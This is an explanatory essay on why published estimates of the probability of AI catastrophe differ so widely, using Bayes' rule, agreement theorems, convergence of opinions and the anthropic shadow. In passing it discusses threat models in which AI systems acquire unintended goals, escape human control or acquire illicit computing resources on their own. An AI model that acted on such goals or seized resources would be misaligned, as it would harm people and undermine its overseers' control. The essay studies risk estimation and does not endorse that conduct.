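# Priors, evidence and the disagreement over the probability of AI catastrophe

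## The spread of estimates and how a prior enters them

Many people who build or study artificial intelligence think it could cause a disaster on the scale of human extinction. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, describes two broad ways this could happen. Someone could use a very capable system to make weapons or attack infrastructure, or people could lose control of a system that pursues its own aims. A person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster is usually called p(doom). The term seems to date from a 2009 comment on the web forum LessWrong, and it spread widely in 2023, after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4.

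Published values run from almost zero to almost one. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who chairs the company AMI Labs, is near the bottom. TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*, from April 2024, put LeCun's figure below 0.01%, which is quoted without a time frame. LeCun has since been less exact. Scribner reports LeCun's view that any guess is a wild one, but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". In May 2026, LeCun called fears of extinction wrong and "extremely destructive", according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026).

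Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. On 8 September 2026, Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans and that "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". Axios quoted the statement the next day in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Hubinger thinks today's models pose little risk, according to Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (2026), but worries about later systems that improve themselves.

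On 17 September 2025, an interviewer asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for his p(doom). Amodei, who dislikes the term, answered a looser question, putting the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). He gave no deadline and did not mention extinction. By June 2026, in the Bloomberg interview *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), his estimate was 10–25% for the collapse of civilization.

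Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, gives the highest estimate. Windows Central's *Will AI end humanity?* (2024) put it at 99.9% within the next century, unless people learn to write complex software with no bugs. TechRadar reported 99.999999%, and Scribner gives 99.99%.

### What the numbers refer to

Some of this spread comes from different definitions of "doom". Some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, argued that these outcomes could have very different probabilities and depend on different questions, so people who don't specify which they mean end up misunderstanding one another.

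One person's estimate can vary widely depending on the event in question. In the spring of 2023, Paul Christiano, who used to run alignment research at OpenAI, gave a 10–20% chance that AI takes over and many or most humans die, the figure in Fortune's *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’* (2023). Christiano also gave about a 50% chance to a wider event, that humanity somehow irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. The press reported both numbers as Christiano's view of doom, and without their definitions they could look like a disagreement between two experts.

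Estimates also differ in the conditions they assume. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) take p(doom) to mean, typically, the probability of extinction within this century. They separate it from the probability of extinction *given* transformative AI, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people can. Geoffrey Irving, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute, gave 50% in October 2026, conditional on someone building superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Someone who agrees with Irving and thinks superintelligence has a one-in-five chance of arriving within ten years would have an unconditional figure of about 10% for the decade, which is the low end of Hubinger's range. A reader commenting on King's post pointed out that estimates also depend on what governments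 and companies do about the risk in the meantime, a condition people rarely state.

Estimates also cover different periods. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, has put the chance of extinction at 10–20% within three decades, according to The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?*. If the risk were the same every year, Hubinger's 10% within the next decade would become 27% over thirty years and 65% over a hundred, so Hinton's estimate would be the lower of the two over the same period, even though his stated figure is as high or higher. A constant yearly risk is a simplification, since many of these people expect the danger to be concentrated around the arrival of very capable systems. Deadlines also change when estimates are repeated. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger's "within the next decade" and a few lines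 later changed it to "by 2030". At a constant yearly risk, 10% over the decade would mean roughly 4% by 2030.

Shendruk's larger complaint is that a p(doom) is "a hunch with a percent sign", and some people who give these estimates would agree. Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observed that inside a laboratory 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented. The estimates can still be compared, provided the comparison allows for how rough they are.

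### Bayes' rule and the size of a gap

A *prior* is the probability a person gives a hypothesis before considering a particular body of evidence, and a *posterior* is the probability they give it afterwards. Bayes' rule connects the two. Its simplest form uses odds, the probability that the hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 25% is odds of 1 to 3.

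Write H for "AI will cause the catastrophe" and E for the evidence. The posterior probability of H is P(H) × P(E given H) ÷ P(E). The posterior probability of not-H is P(not-H) × P(E given not-H) ÷ P(E). Divide one by the other and P(E), which is usually the hardest term to estimate, cancels:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is P(E given H) ÷ P(E given not-H), the probability of the evidence if the catastrophe is coming divided by its probability if it is not. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds of catastrophe unchanged, and a ratio of 3 triples them.

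Because the rule multiplies, logarithms turn it into addition. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and one bit is a doubling of the odds. For two people, A and B:

gap in bits = log₂(B's prior odds ÷ A's prior odds) + log₂(B's likelihood ratio ÷ A's likelihood ratio)

Measured in log odds, the difference between two people's posteriors equals the difference between their priors plus the difference between their readings of the evidence.

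In a hypothetical example, person A starts with a 1% probability of catastrophe, finds the evidence neutral, and stays at 1%. Person B starts at 10%, finds the evidence three times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not, and ends at 25%.

| | A | B | B ÷ A | Gap in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | 1 to 99 | 1 to 9 | 11 | 3.46 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.58 |
| Posterior odds | 1 to 99 | 1 to 3 | 33 | 5.04 |

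Their final odds differ by a factor of 33, the product of a factor of 11 from their priors and a factor of 3 from their readings of the evidence. On a log scale, the priors account for about 69% of the difference (3.46 of 5.04 bits).

The log scale matters because, in percentage points, the share of the disagreement due to priors depends on which difference is removed first. The two people end 24 points apart. Changing A's prior to B's first moves A from 1% to 10%, so priors seem to account for 9 of the 24 points, or 38%. Changing A's reading of the evidence first moves A only from 1% to 2.9%, which leaves the other 22 points, or 92%, to priors. In bits, the share is 69% in either order. Such a share makes sense only when both differences push the same way. If B had started at 10% but read the evidence as lowering the odds by a factor of three, the readings would have offset part of the difference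 in priors, and the share due to priors would exceed 100%.

Measuring gaps in bits also helps show how much of the public spread could come from differences in wording. Christiano's probabilities for his two events differ by two or three bits. Extending a deadline from a decade to a century, at a constant yearly risk of about 1%, adds about four bits. Hubinger's 10% and Amodei's 25% are only 1.6 bits apart, so the difference between "kills all humans" and "goes really badly" could easily account for the whole gap. LeCun's 0.01% is ten bits from Hubinger's 10% and 23 bits from the lowest of Yampolskiy's figures. Differences in wording seem unlikely to explain gaps that large.

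The scale works poorly for estimates near 0% or 100%. The figures in circulation for Yampolskiy range from 99.9% to 99.999999%, a gap of nearly 17 bits. That is more than the distance from LeCun to Hubinger, and it seems unlikely that anyone measured those extra nines. An estimate of zero is a bigger problem, because odds of zero stay at zero whatever likelihood ratio multiplies them. The investor Marc Andreessen gave 0% in 2024, which taken literally means that no evidence could ever change his mind. It is probably better to read such numbers as "very sure" and not calculate with them.

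A more serious difficulty is that nobody observes a prior. Hubinger and LeCun published posteriors, and a posterior alone doesn't determine the prior and likelihood ratio behind it. B's 25% could have come from a prior of 10% and a likelihood ratio of 3, a prior of 1% and a ratio of 33, or a prior of 50% and a ratio of one third. To tell these apart, someone has to ask B for the prior and the ratio separately, or watch how B responds to new evidence.

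Even perfect recall would not settle the split between priors and evidence, because the split depends on what counts as background knowledge. Suppose A and B both stood at 1% in 2010. B then read the theoretical case for AI risk and judged it 11 times as likely to look that convincing if catastrophe was coming than if it was not, which raised B's estimate to 10% by 2022. A read the same case and stayed at 1%. From 2022 on, both update as in the earlier example. Priors then make up 69% of their disagreement if "the evidence" means everything since 2022, but none of it if it means everything since 2010. A claim that a dispute "comes down to priors" is therefore incomplete without a starting date, or at least a list of what counts as evidence.

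### When two people can go on disagreeing

In "Agreeing to Disagree" (1976), the mathematician Robert Aumann proved a result that makes any lasting disagreement look odd. Suppose two people start with the same prior, learn different things, and update by Bayes' rule. Suppose also that their current probabilities for some event are *common knowledge*, meaning that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Then their probabilities must be equal, even if they haven't told each other any of their evidence.

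The proof starts with the set of situations that are possible given what A and B commonly know. Within that set, A's private information could have come out in several ways, but A's probability for the event must be the same in all of them, or it would not be common knowledge. The shared prior's probability for the event, given the whole set, is an average of these identical numbers, so it equals A's probability. The same reasoning applies to B, with the same prior and the same set, so A's and B's probabilities are equal.

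An example from Aumann's paper, put here in terms of cards, shows why knowing each other's estimates is not enough to make two people agree. Someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and Ann and Bob each estimate the probability that it is a 1 or a 4. Ann learns whether the card belongs to the pair 1–2 or the pair 3–4, while Bob learns only whether it is the 4. The card is in fact the 1, so Ann's estimate is one half and Bob's, with only the 4 ruled out, is one third. Each can work out the other's estimate, but Bob doesn't know that Ann knows his. For all he knows the card is the 3, in which case Ann could not have ruled out the 4 and would not know whether his estimate was one third or certainty.

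Ann and Bob now announce their probabilities to each other. Bob says one third, so everyone learns the card is not the 4. Ann still says one half, which rules out the 3, because if the card were the 3, she would now be sure the answer was no. That leaves Bob with the 1 and the 2, so he moves to one half, and they agree after sharing only their probabilities. John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that, with a finite number of possibilities, such exchanges always end in agreement.

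No two people meet Aumann's conditions exactly, but small departures from those conditions don't explain large disagreements. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet showed in 1989 that near-common knowledge forces near-agreement, and Ziv Hellman showed in 2013 that priors that are close, in a precise sense, allow only a small gap between posteriors. A difference of ten or twenty bits therefore requires a large departure from at least one of the conditions.

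The theorem implies that if two people know each other's probability estimates for the same event and still disagree, they started from different priors, they have information they have not fully exchanged, or at least one of them is not reasoning as Bayes' rule requires.

That list does not include different readings of the same evidence, although they account for 1.58 bits of the gap between A and B. They are missing because Aumann's prior covers more than the hypothesis. It assigns a probability to every combination of hypothesis and evidence, which fixes how likely each piece of evidence would be if catastrophe were coming. Two people with the same prior in this wide sense, and the same information, would therefore compute the same likelihood ratio. If A and B read one report differently, their wider priors must differ, one of them must know something the other does not, or at least one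 of them must have made a mistake. Whether reason requires people to share a prior is a separate and disputed question.

The public numbers are about as widely known as such estimates get. Jacob Coxon's resignation post, which Hubinger was endorsing, had over 110 million views within days. But the theorem applies only if people's real probabilities are common knowledge, and many listeners doubt that they have heard them. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press and "express fear privately". Critics of the companies suspect the reverse, that the warnings inflate valuations and invite regulation that would favour the incumbents. A listener who holds either view has a reason not to move toward a stated number. Some information also remains unexchanged, because staff have seen models that the public has not.

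Hinton is unusual in reporting the adjustment. In June 2024 Hinton gave more than 50% as an independent impression and 10–20% after taking other people's opinions into account, a shift of at least two bits toward people who are less worried. Aumann's reasoners would do roughly the same, but they would keep adjusting until their estimates matched. Two of Hinton's estimates are therefore in circulation, and only the higher one reflects Hinton's own reading of the evidence.

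People can also depart far from ideal reasoning. In survey work connected with a 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risks, the median member of the public put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5% when asked for a percentage, but at about 1 in 30 million when asked for odds and given examples of very rare events. The two answers differ by more than 20 bits, nearly as much as LeCun's and Yampolskiy's estimates, even though the respondents had learned nothing about extinction in between.

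## The view that current evidence cannot choose between the hypotheses

When people with different priors see the same evidence, their probabilities usually move closer together. Statisticians call this the washing out of priors, and several theorems state when it happens. Anyone who thinks that priors explain most of the spread in p(doom) has to explain why it hasn't happened with AI. The usual explanation is that the rival hypotheses predict the same things about the present. If so, the evidence so far doesn't favor any of them over the others, and people's probabilities are still close to their priors.

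### What the convergence theorems guarantee

In 1954 Leonard Savage proved an early version of the result that shared evidence can bring people with different priors into agreement. Suppose there are a few hypotheses, each of which gives definite probabilities to a long series of independent observations. Two people give these hypotheses different priors, but neither gives the true one a probability of zero. As the observations accumulate, both people become almost certain of the true hypothesis.

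The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another. If a true hypothesis and a false one predict the observations differently, each observation adds, on average, some number of bits in favour of the true one, and the total eventually exceeds any head start that a prior gave the false one. If the two predict the observations equally well, each observation adds zero bits, so collecting more of them doesn't help choose between the hypotheses.

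Even when evidence makes two people's probabilities converge, the gap in bits may not shrink. Suppose A and B from the earlier example, who start at 1% and 10%, see evidence that both consider 1,000 times more likely if catastrophe is not coming than if it is. A falls to 0.001% and B to 0.011%. The difference in percentage points almost disappears, but B's odds are still 11 times A's. Evidence that both people interpret in the same way brings their probabilities together only by pushing both close to 0% or 100%.

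David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a more general theorem in 1962 that does not require independent observations. Its main condition, as QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains, is that neither person rules out anything the other considers possible. Each can then be certain that, as they watch the same events, the largest difference between their probabilities across all future events will shrink to zero.

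Without that condition, merging can fail completely. If one person is certain a coin lands heads 30% of the time and another is certain it lands heads 75% of the time, no number of flips will change either person's mind. The failure can also be one-sided. Someone who is sure the coin favours tails can never learn that it favours heads, while an open-minded observer of the same flips can.

The theorem also gives no rate of convergence. In one of QuantEcon's simulations, two people initially expect a coin to land heads 11% and 89% of the time, while the true rate is 65%. After 600 flips, they differ by only about one percentage point on the next flip, but they still differ by 23 points on some event in the longer future. In examples like this one, this larger gap shrinks with the square root of the number of flips, so halving it takes four times as many. Convergence was slowest for coins that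 landed heads less than 0.4% of the time, because one of the two people had given such low rates almost no prior weight. Differences in priors can therefore be slow to wash out for rare events, even when people can observe thousands of trials.

The theorem can hold for a catastrophe and still be useless. Suppose two people agree that one of two models is true. In the first, AI develops without disaster until 2040 and then kills everyone. In the second, the disaster never comes. One person gives the first model a probability of 1% and the other gives it 10%. Neither rules out anything the other allows, so Blackwell and Dubins' condition holds. But the models make identical predictions until 2040, so neither person has any reason to change their probability before then. They will agree only in 2040, too late for their agreement to affect the outcome.

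### The argument from description languages

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay from February 2026, develops the idea that none of the current evidence about AI catastrophe can distinguish between the hypotheses. It calls a probability *canonical* if all reasonable scientific frameworks yield roughly the same value from the available evidence.

The chance that a large asteroid will hit the Earth is canonical in this sense, although nobody has watched such an impact. Astronomers measure an asteroid's position, each measurement rules out some of its possible orbits, and everyone applies the same laws of motion. People who began with very different guesses therefore end up with nearly the same estimate. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, noted that direct searches of the sky already mattered more for estimating impact risk than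 counting old craters. So a probability doesn't have to depend on the prior just because the event has no precedent. It is harder to estimate whether people would manage to deflect the asteroid, and the blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that there is no reliable empirical way to do it.

According to the essay, AI differs because people disagree about the mechanism itself. In one family of models, advanced systems acquire goals that nobody intended and eventually act on them. In another, governments and companies adapt in time and keep the systems under control. The author holds that both fit the history of AI so far equally well, so the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1 and would stay there after another year without a disaster. The author calls this *evidential screening*.

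The author suggests that if the evidence can't set the weights of the two families, the language a person uses to describe the world does. The author draws on algorithmic information theory, which measures a model's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Each extra bit halves the model's prior, so a model ten bits longer than its rival starts out about a thousand times less probable.

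The length of a program depends on the programming language. A language with ready-made terms for misaligned goals and deception makes the story of an AI takeover short and the story of institutions adapting long, while a language with ready-made terms for institutions does the reverse. The author illustrates the first language with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher known for predicting that superintelligence would kill everyone, and the second with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who recently compared building human-level AI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. These are only illustrations, and the author acknowledges that Bostrom's paper does not forecast the probability of doom and works through the consequences of values from 1% to 99%.

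The author argues that averaging over many models, most of them moderate, would not cancel out these effects, because changing the language changes the weight of whole families at once. For example, suppose the high-risk models give catastrophe a probability of 90% and the low-risk models give it 1%. One person's language favors the high-risk family by five bits, or prior odds of 32 to 1, and another's favors the low-risk family by the same amount. If the evidence is neutral, the first person's overall probability of catastrophe is 87% and the second's is 4%. Three bits of evidence against the high-risk family would lower these probabilities only to 72% and 1.3%.

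The choice of language can cause only a limited number of bits of disagreement. A translator can be written between any two general-purpose programming languages, so a model's length in the two can differ by at most the length of the translator. The author believes this limit is very high for frameworks as different as these, but doesn't estimate it.

The economist Charles Manski calls this result *partial identification*: the data narrow a quantity to a range but no further. Suppose a pollster contacts 1,000 people, 800 of them answer, and 60% of those say yes. The share of yes among all 1,000 must be between 48% and 68%, depending on how the other 200 would have answered. Contacting a million people would not shrink that range if a fifth of them still refused to answer. To get a single number, the pollster has to assume something about the people who didn't answer. In the example with two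 languages, the range runs from 1% to 90%, and a person's prior determines their estimate within it.

The essay also makes a separate argument about definitions. Some people define existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential. No finite stretch of history can confirm that a loss is permanent, since recovery could always come later, so any rule that classifies futures as "doom" or "not doom" after a finite time will misclassify some of them. The author shows that reducing these errors requires an increasingly complicated rule, with details that neither data nor computation can supply. This is a problem for open-ended definitions, but it does not affect estimates of the probability that AI will kill everyone by 2100, because whether that happens will be settled by the deadline.

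### Whether the models really agree about the present

The essay is inconsistent about how much it has established. The main text claims that the argument "proves that more data won't save us", but the mathematical appendix only defines evidential screening, and its central theorem assumes that screening holds. The theorem therefore shows that people's estimates can stay far apart if rival models give nearly the same probability to everything that has happened so far and people's languages favour different models. The essay does not specify a model of AI development or calculate how well one fits the record, so its claim that the models agree about the present is an assumption.

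A defender could say that such pairs of models are easy to construct. Any model that fits the history of AI so far can be given two different endings. Both versions fit that history equally well, so the likelihood ratio between them is exactly 1.

But the same argument applies to asteroids. A model in which gravity behaves normally until 2040 and then changes also fits all of astronomers' measurements. They can ignore it because everyone gives it a negligible prior. Measurements of orbits settle the question only because people already agree about the mechanism, so asteroids and AI differ partly in how widely people share priors. This supports the view that priors matter, but it weakens the claim that AI catastrophe is a special kind of event that data cannot inform.

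People who hold these views also give reasons for them, such as a belief that training tends to produce goals nobody intended, and such reasons usually have some implications for present systems. Small differences in those implications would add up. Suppose the high-risk models had given ten independent observations a probability of 40% each, and the low-risk models had given them 60%. Each observation is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, but together they favour the low-risk family by a factor of 58, or nearly six bits. In the earlier example, that would take the first person from 87% to 33%. Screening therefore requires the models to agree closely about the whole record taken together. Critics who think that everyday knowledge of algorithms, politics and economics is ample evidence deny that the models agree this closely.

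The author's second argument concerns evidence whose implications differ between the models. Suppose a new AI system discovers many unknown security flaws in software. One person raises their estimate of the risk because they conclude that capabilities are outrunning control, while another lowers theirs because they expect the discovery to frighten governments into regulating AI. If enough of the evidence is like this, the gap between their estimates grows and shrinks without steadily closing.

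The number of observations needed for agreement then depends on the share that widen the gap. If the gap is ten bits and each observation changes it by one bit, ten observations are enough when all of them narrow it. If 40% widen it, agreement takes 50 observations on average, and if 49% do, it takes 500. If more than half widen it, the two people may never agree.

This argument is more plausible than the first, but the two can't apply to the same evidence. If every model two people are considering gives an observation the same probability, that observation can't move their beliefs in opposite directions. So when news about AI does move people's beliefs in opposite directions, some of their models must give that news different probabilities, and their disagreement isn't due to a lack of relevant evidence.

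The essay proposes that opponents look for *agreed precursors*, events that both sides expect to come before a catastrophe and whose meaning they settle in advance. One suggestion is an AI system that acquires $100 million of illicit computing resources on its own. Suppose such an event has a 20% chance each year under the high-risk models and a 2% chance under the low-risk models. One occurrence would then favour the high-risk models by a factor of 10, while five years without one would favour the low-risk models by a factor of about 2.8. If such precursors exist, the models already make different predictions about the near future, and screening lasts only until somebody works out those predictions.

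### Ten years without a catastrophe

The author claims that even a thousand years of safe AI would not outweigh the priors. That depends on what the high-risk models predict for those years. If they imply a 1% risk every year, the chance of a thousand safe years is about 1 in 23,000, so that record would be overwhelming evidence against them. The claim can be true only of models in which the danger starts later or depends on a capability that AI doesn't reach in that time.

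A simple model shows how much years without a catastrophe can change estimates of annual risk. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is the same every year, and two people are unsure what it is. Each describes their uncertainty with a Beta distribution, a standard way to spread belief over the possible values of an unknown probability. A Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution has a mean of *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*), and by QuantEcon's updating rule, *n* years without a catastrophe change it to Beta(*a*, *b* + *n*). The pessimist starts with Beta(1, 9), which has a mean of 10%, and the optimist with Beta(1, 999), which has a mean of 0.1%.

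| Years without catastrophe | Pessimist's annual risk | Optimist's annual risk | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.1% | 100 |
| 10 | 5% | 0.099% | about 50 |
| 100 | 0.91% | 0.091% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.099% | 0.05% | about 2 |

Ten quiet years halve the pessimist's estimate but barely change the optimist's, because a Beta prior works like a record of past experience. The pessimist's prior is equivalent to about ten years of observation and the optimist's to about a thousand, so ten more years double the first record and lengthen the second by 1%. The pessimist would need a thousand quiet years to reach the estimate the optimist holds after ten.

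The same result can be expressed in bits of evidence. Before the ten years began, the pessimist would have given a 47% chance of getting through them without a catastrophe, and the optimist 99%. The quiet decade is therefore about twice as likely on the optimist's view, which is roughly one bit of evidence in the optimist's favor, but the two started more than six bits apart.

The pessimist in this example is more extreme than most real ones, since a 53% chance of catastrophe in the first decade is far above Hubinger's figure. A more important simplification is counting every year as a trial. If AI could not yet cause a catastrophe in any of the ten years, surviving them was guaranteed, however risky more capable systems may be. The likelihood ratio is then 1, both people keep their original estimates, and the ratio between those estimates stays at 100. If only the last two years counted,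 the pessimist's estimate would fall to 8.3% and the ratio to about 83.

Many people who worry about an AI catastrophe, including Hubinger, expect the danger to come from later systems. If they are right, a decade without one is what we should expect, and it would be a mistake to find it reassuring. But this also removes a chance to prove them wrong, unless they say in advance which systems would be dangerous enough that surviving them would count as evidence against their view.

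Counting past harm does not solve the problem. Titotal gives the example of terrorism, for which researchers have compiled records of more than 13,000 attacks over fifty years. Attacks become rarer at a predictable rate as the number of deaths rises. Extending that pattern to the whole human population gives a probability of about 3 in a billion that terrorism causes extinction within fifty years.

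Titotal advises against taking this number seriously, because the pattern covers three orders of magnitude and the extrapolation adds seven more. The pattern's exponent also varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period. Across seven orders of magnitude, that difference would change the answer by a factor of about 30 billion. For AI there are far fewer deaths to count, and a trend fitted to them would describe current technology, while the worry is about future technology. Which past cases provide a suitable base rate for AI is a separate question.

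### Whether survival counts as evidence at all

There is also a more general reason to doubt that a past without catastrophe means the risk is low. A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to look back on it, so every observer will find a history without one. Ćirković and colleagues called the unobservable part of history the *anthropic shadow* and argued that it makes people underestimate the risk of extreme events.

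The main example Ćirković and colleagues use is a supervolcano with a 50% chance of erupting in a given period and a 10% chance that humanity survives if it does. Out of 100 possible histories, 50 contain an eruption, and people survive in 5 of those and in all 50 of the others. Only 5 of the 55 histories with survivors, or 9%, contain an eruption, although the true chance was 50%. An estimate from the surviving record would therefore be too low by a factor of 5.5. The factor grows as the event becomes deadlier, and Ćirković and colleagues concluded that historical estimates deserve no confidence for events certain to cause extinction.

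Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this calculation leaves out the evidence from survival itself. Survivors' records will tend to show fewer eruptions than the underlying risk would suggest, but survival over many periods is evidence that the risk is low, and the two effects cancel.

The algebra is short. Suppose the chance of an eruption is *p* in each period, the chance of surviving one is *q*, and the record shows *k* eruptions in *n* periods, all of which people survived. The probability of any particular record of this kind is

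*p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*) × *q*^*k*

The last factor does not contain *p*, so it does not affect which values of *p* the record supports. The remaining factors are the same as for a coin that landed heads *k* times in *n* flips. Someone who knows the whole record should therefore estimate the risk as they would estimate the bias of a coin, and with a long enough record the estimate will be close to the observed frequency.

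The argument for a shadow is appealing largely because of an analogy with a fishing net. If a net has six-inch holes, a catch without small fish shows nothing about how many small fish are in the pond. Thomas replies that this depends on why the holes are so large. If someone designed the net to catch every fish in that pond, the holes are evidence that there are no small fish. Similarly, the fact that people have survived a long series of dangerous periods is evidence that the periods were not so dangerous. Thomas also imagines an observer on Mars who would have existed whatever happened on Earth. No shadow affects the Martian's view, so the Martian can learn from Earth's record in the ordinary way. Someone on Earth with the same information should reach the same estimate.

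A few unusual assumptions might preserve some of the effect. In the discussion of a forum post sharing Rose's *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), one commenter considered a world equally likely to have a 50% or a 10% risk per period. After one period of survival, the two best-known rules for reasoning from one's own existence both lower the probability of the riskier case from 50% to 36%, just as ordinary evidence would. The probability would stay at 50% only under a rule that takes as given the date at which a person is alive and ignores how unlikely it was that anyone would survive until then. The commenter doubted that anyone defends such a rule. Another participant found that the two standard rules can differ slightly when there are several planets, but considered a large anthropic shadow unlikely.

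Thomas has the stronger argument, and years in which AI could have caused a catastrophe but did not should count as ordinary evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on how many such years there have been. Humans have survived natural hazards for about 200,000 years, which supports an annual extinction risk of 1 in 100 million about a million times more strongly than a risk of 7 in 100,000. Ten years without an AI catastrophe would support an annual risk of 0.1% only 2.8 times more strongly than a risk of 10%. Supporting the lower risk a million times more strongly would take about 130 years without a catastrophe, all with AI capable of causing one.

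## The view that evidence is plentiful and the dispute is over its meaning

Many people reject the idea that the evidence so far is neutral. A reader who commented on *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* imagined a planet that no meteor has ever hit, whose inhabitants now see one the size of the Moon heading towards them. They have no past impacts to count, but they know physics and geology, and it would be strange for them to call their chance of extinction unknowable. The commenter thinks people are in a similar position with AI, because they know a great deal about algorithms, economics and politics, and these are the subjects they debate when they argue about doom. On this view, an ideal reasoner with unlimited patience could use what people already know to outweigh any relevant prior.

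### How much evidence one remark can carry

The commenter's slogan is also the title of a short post by Mark Xu, *Strong evidence is common*. Xu recalls answering "Mark Xu" when someone asked for a name. Before the answer, the odds that a stranger had that name were at best 1 to 1,000,000. Afterwards, the listener would probably have accepted a bet at 20 to 1 that Xu's driving licence showed the same name. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 20 million, or 24 bits. LeCun's 0.01% and the lowest of Yampolskiy's figures are only 23 bits apart, so hearing the name provided more evidence than it would take to move someone from one estimate to the other.

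The remark is so informative because people rarely claim a particular name falsely. If one person in twenty lied and picked a name at random from a million, the chance of hearing "Mark Xu" from someone with another name would be 1 in 20 million. Speaker and listener also agree at least roughly on how often people lie about their names.

Warnings about AI are much harder to interpret. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 60% chance that researchers at a laboratory would warn of catastrophe if the danger were real, and a 50% chance if it were not, since warnings also attract attention and investment. A warning then has a likelihood ratio of 1.2, or about a quarter of a bit. *Weak Evidence is Common*, a reply to Xu, argues that strong evidence is common for questions with mostly honest sources and tiny priors, such as what someone's name is. AI catastrophe fits that description poorly, since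 well-informed sources contradict one another and some have money at stake.

Making an unlikely hypothesis plausible is also easier than making a plausible one certain. Hearing someone give the two words "Mark Xu" as their name is enough to make it their likely name, but near-certainty would require ruling out jokes, nicknames and mishearings. Similarly, a good argument might raise the probability of extinction from negligible to worrying, but justifying 99.9% would take much more.

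The essay replies that evidence, however plentiful, matters only if it favours one hypothesis over another. Xu's answer gives 24 bits of evidence for one name but none on whether Xu was born in March or April. The essay suggests that most of what people know about AI likewise does not help decide between the hypotheses. The imaginary planet is a different case because its inhabitants already agree on the mechanism, as people do about the asteroids discussed earlier.

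The author concedes that some frameworks predict certain details better than others. But they consider successful models modular, which suggests that a framework's proponents could replace a weak component and keep their forecast of how things end.

Such repairs leave a view less probable than it was. Suppose someone believes that training tends to give AI systems goals nobody intended, and that these goals should already be visible, but researchers look and find none. The believer can add that such goals appear only in more capable systems, which makes the view fit the record perfectly. But if that version had an eighth of the view's original probability, and the evidence ruled out the rest, the view as a whole has lost three bits. The essay's rule that longer models deserve lower priors implies a similar penalty. People who said all along that the danger would come later lose nothing, so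 the penalty depends on what each person expected beforehand.

The commenter also argued that an ideal reasoner could simulate a million civilizations building superintelligence, atom by atom, and count how many survive. The author answered that unlimited computing power doesn't supply missing data, because the reasoner would still have to consider every set of laws that fits what it has seen. This reply seems weak when applied to AI, because few disputes about AI depend on unknown physics, and engineers know exactly what operations their computers perform. For an ideal reasoner, much of the problem would be working out the consequences of known rules. The commenter is probably right about what such a reasoner could learn, but no human can run the simulation, so the argument does little to show that the available evidence should already have led people to agree.

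### What opponents disagree about when they explain themselves

If people mostly interpret shared facts differently, that should show in the reasons they give. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, tested this on 491 of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. The interviews often last two or three hours.

Two language models separately summarized what each guest said about the effects and risks of AI, and a third combined their summaries. The same three models then broke each guest's reasoning into conclusions and premises. They sorted the premises into five types: claims about present or past facts, forecasts, claims about causes, value judgements and definitions. They also added premises that a guest seemed to rely on but didn't state.

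This produced 1,943 conclusions about AI. Of these, 209 concerned existential risk, and 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The models compared every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different person, and classified 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs as contradictory. For each contradiction, they looked for premises that could not both be true. They labeled a disagreement a *root* if it did not depend on any other, and a *derivative* if it would disappear once the two sides settled a root.

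The results below cover the 7,477 pairs in which the models found at least one such clash. The last column gives the shares that Koçak and colleagues would expect if people disagreed about each type of premise in proportion to how often they used it. The figures for definitions are what remains after subtracting the other four types.

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Expected share |
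|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definitional | 4.1% | 5.5% |

About two-thirds of the roots of disagreement concern causes or forecasts. Guests stated facts more often than anything else, but their opponents contradicted those facts only half as often as expected. Still, nearly a fifth of the roots are factual, so the two sides do not fully agree on the facts.

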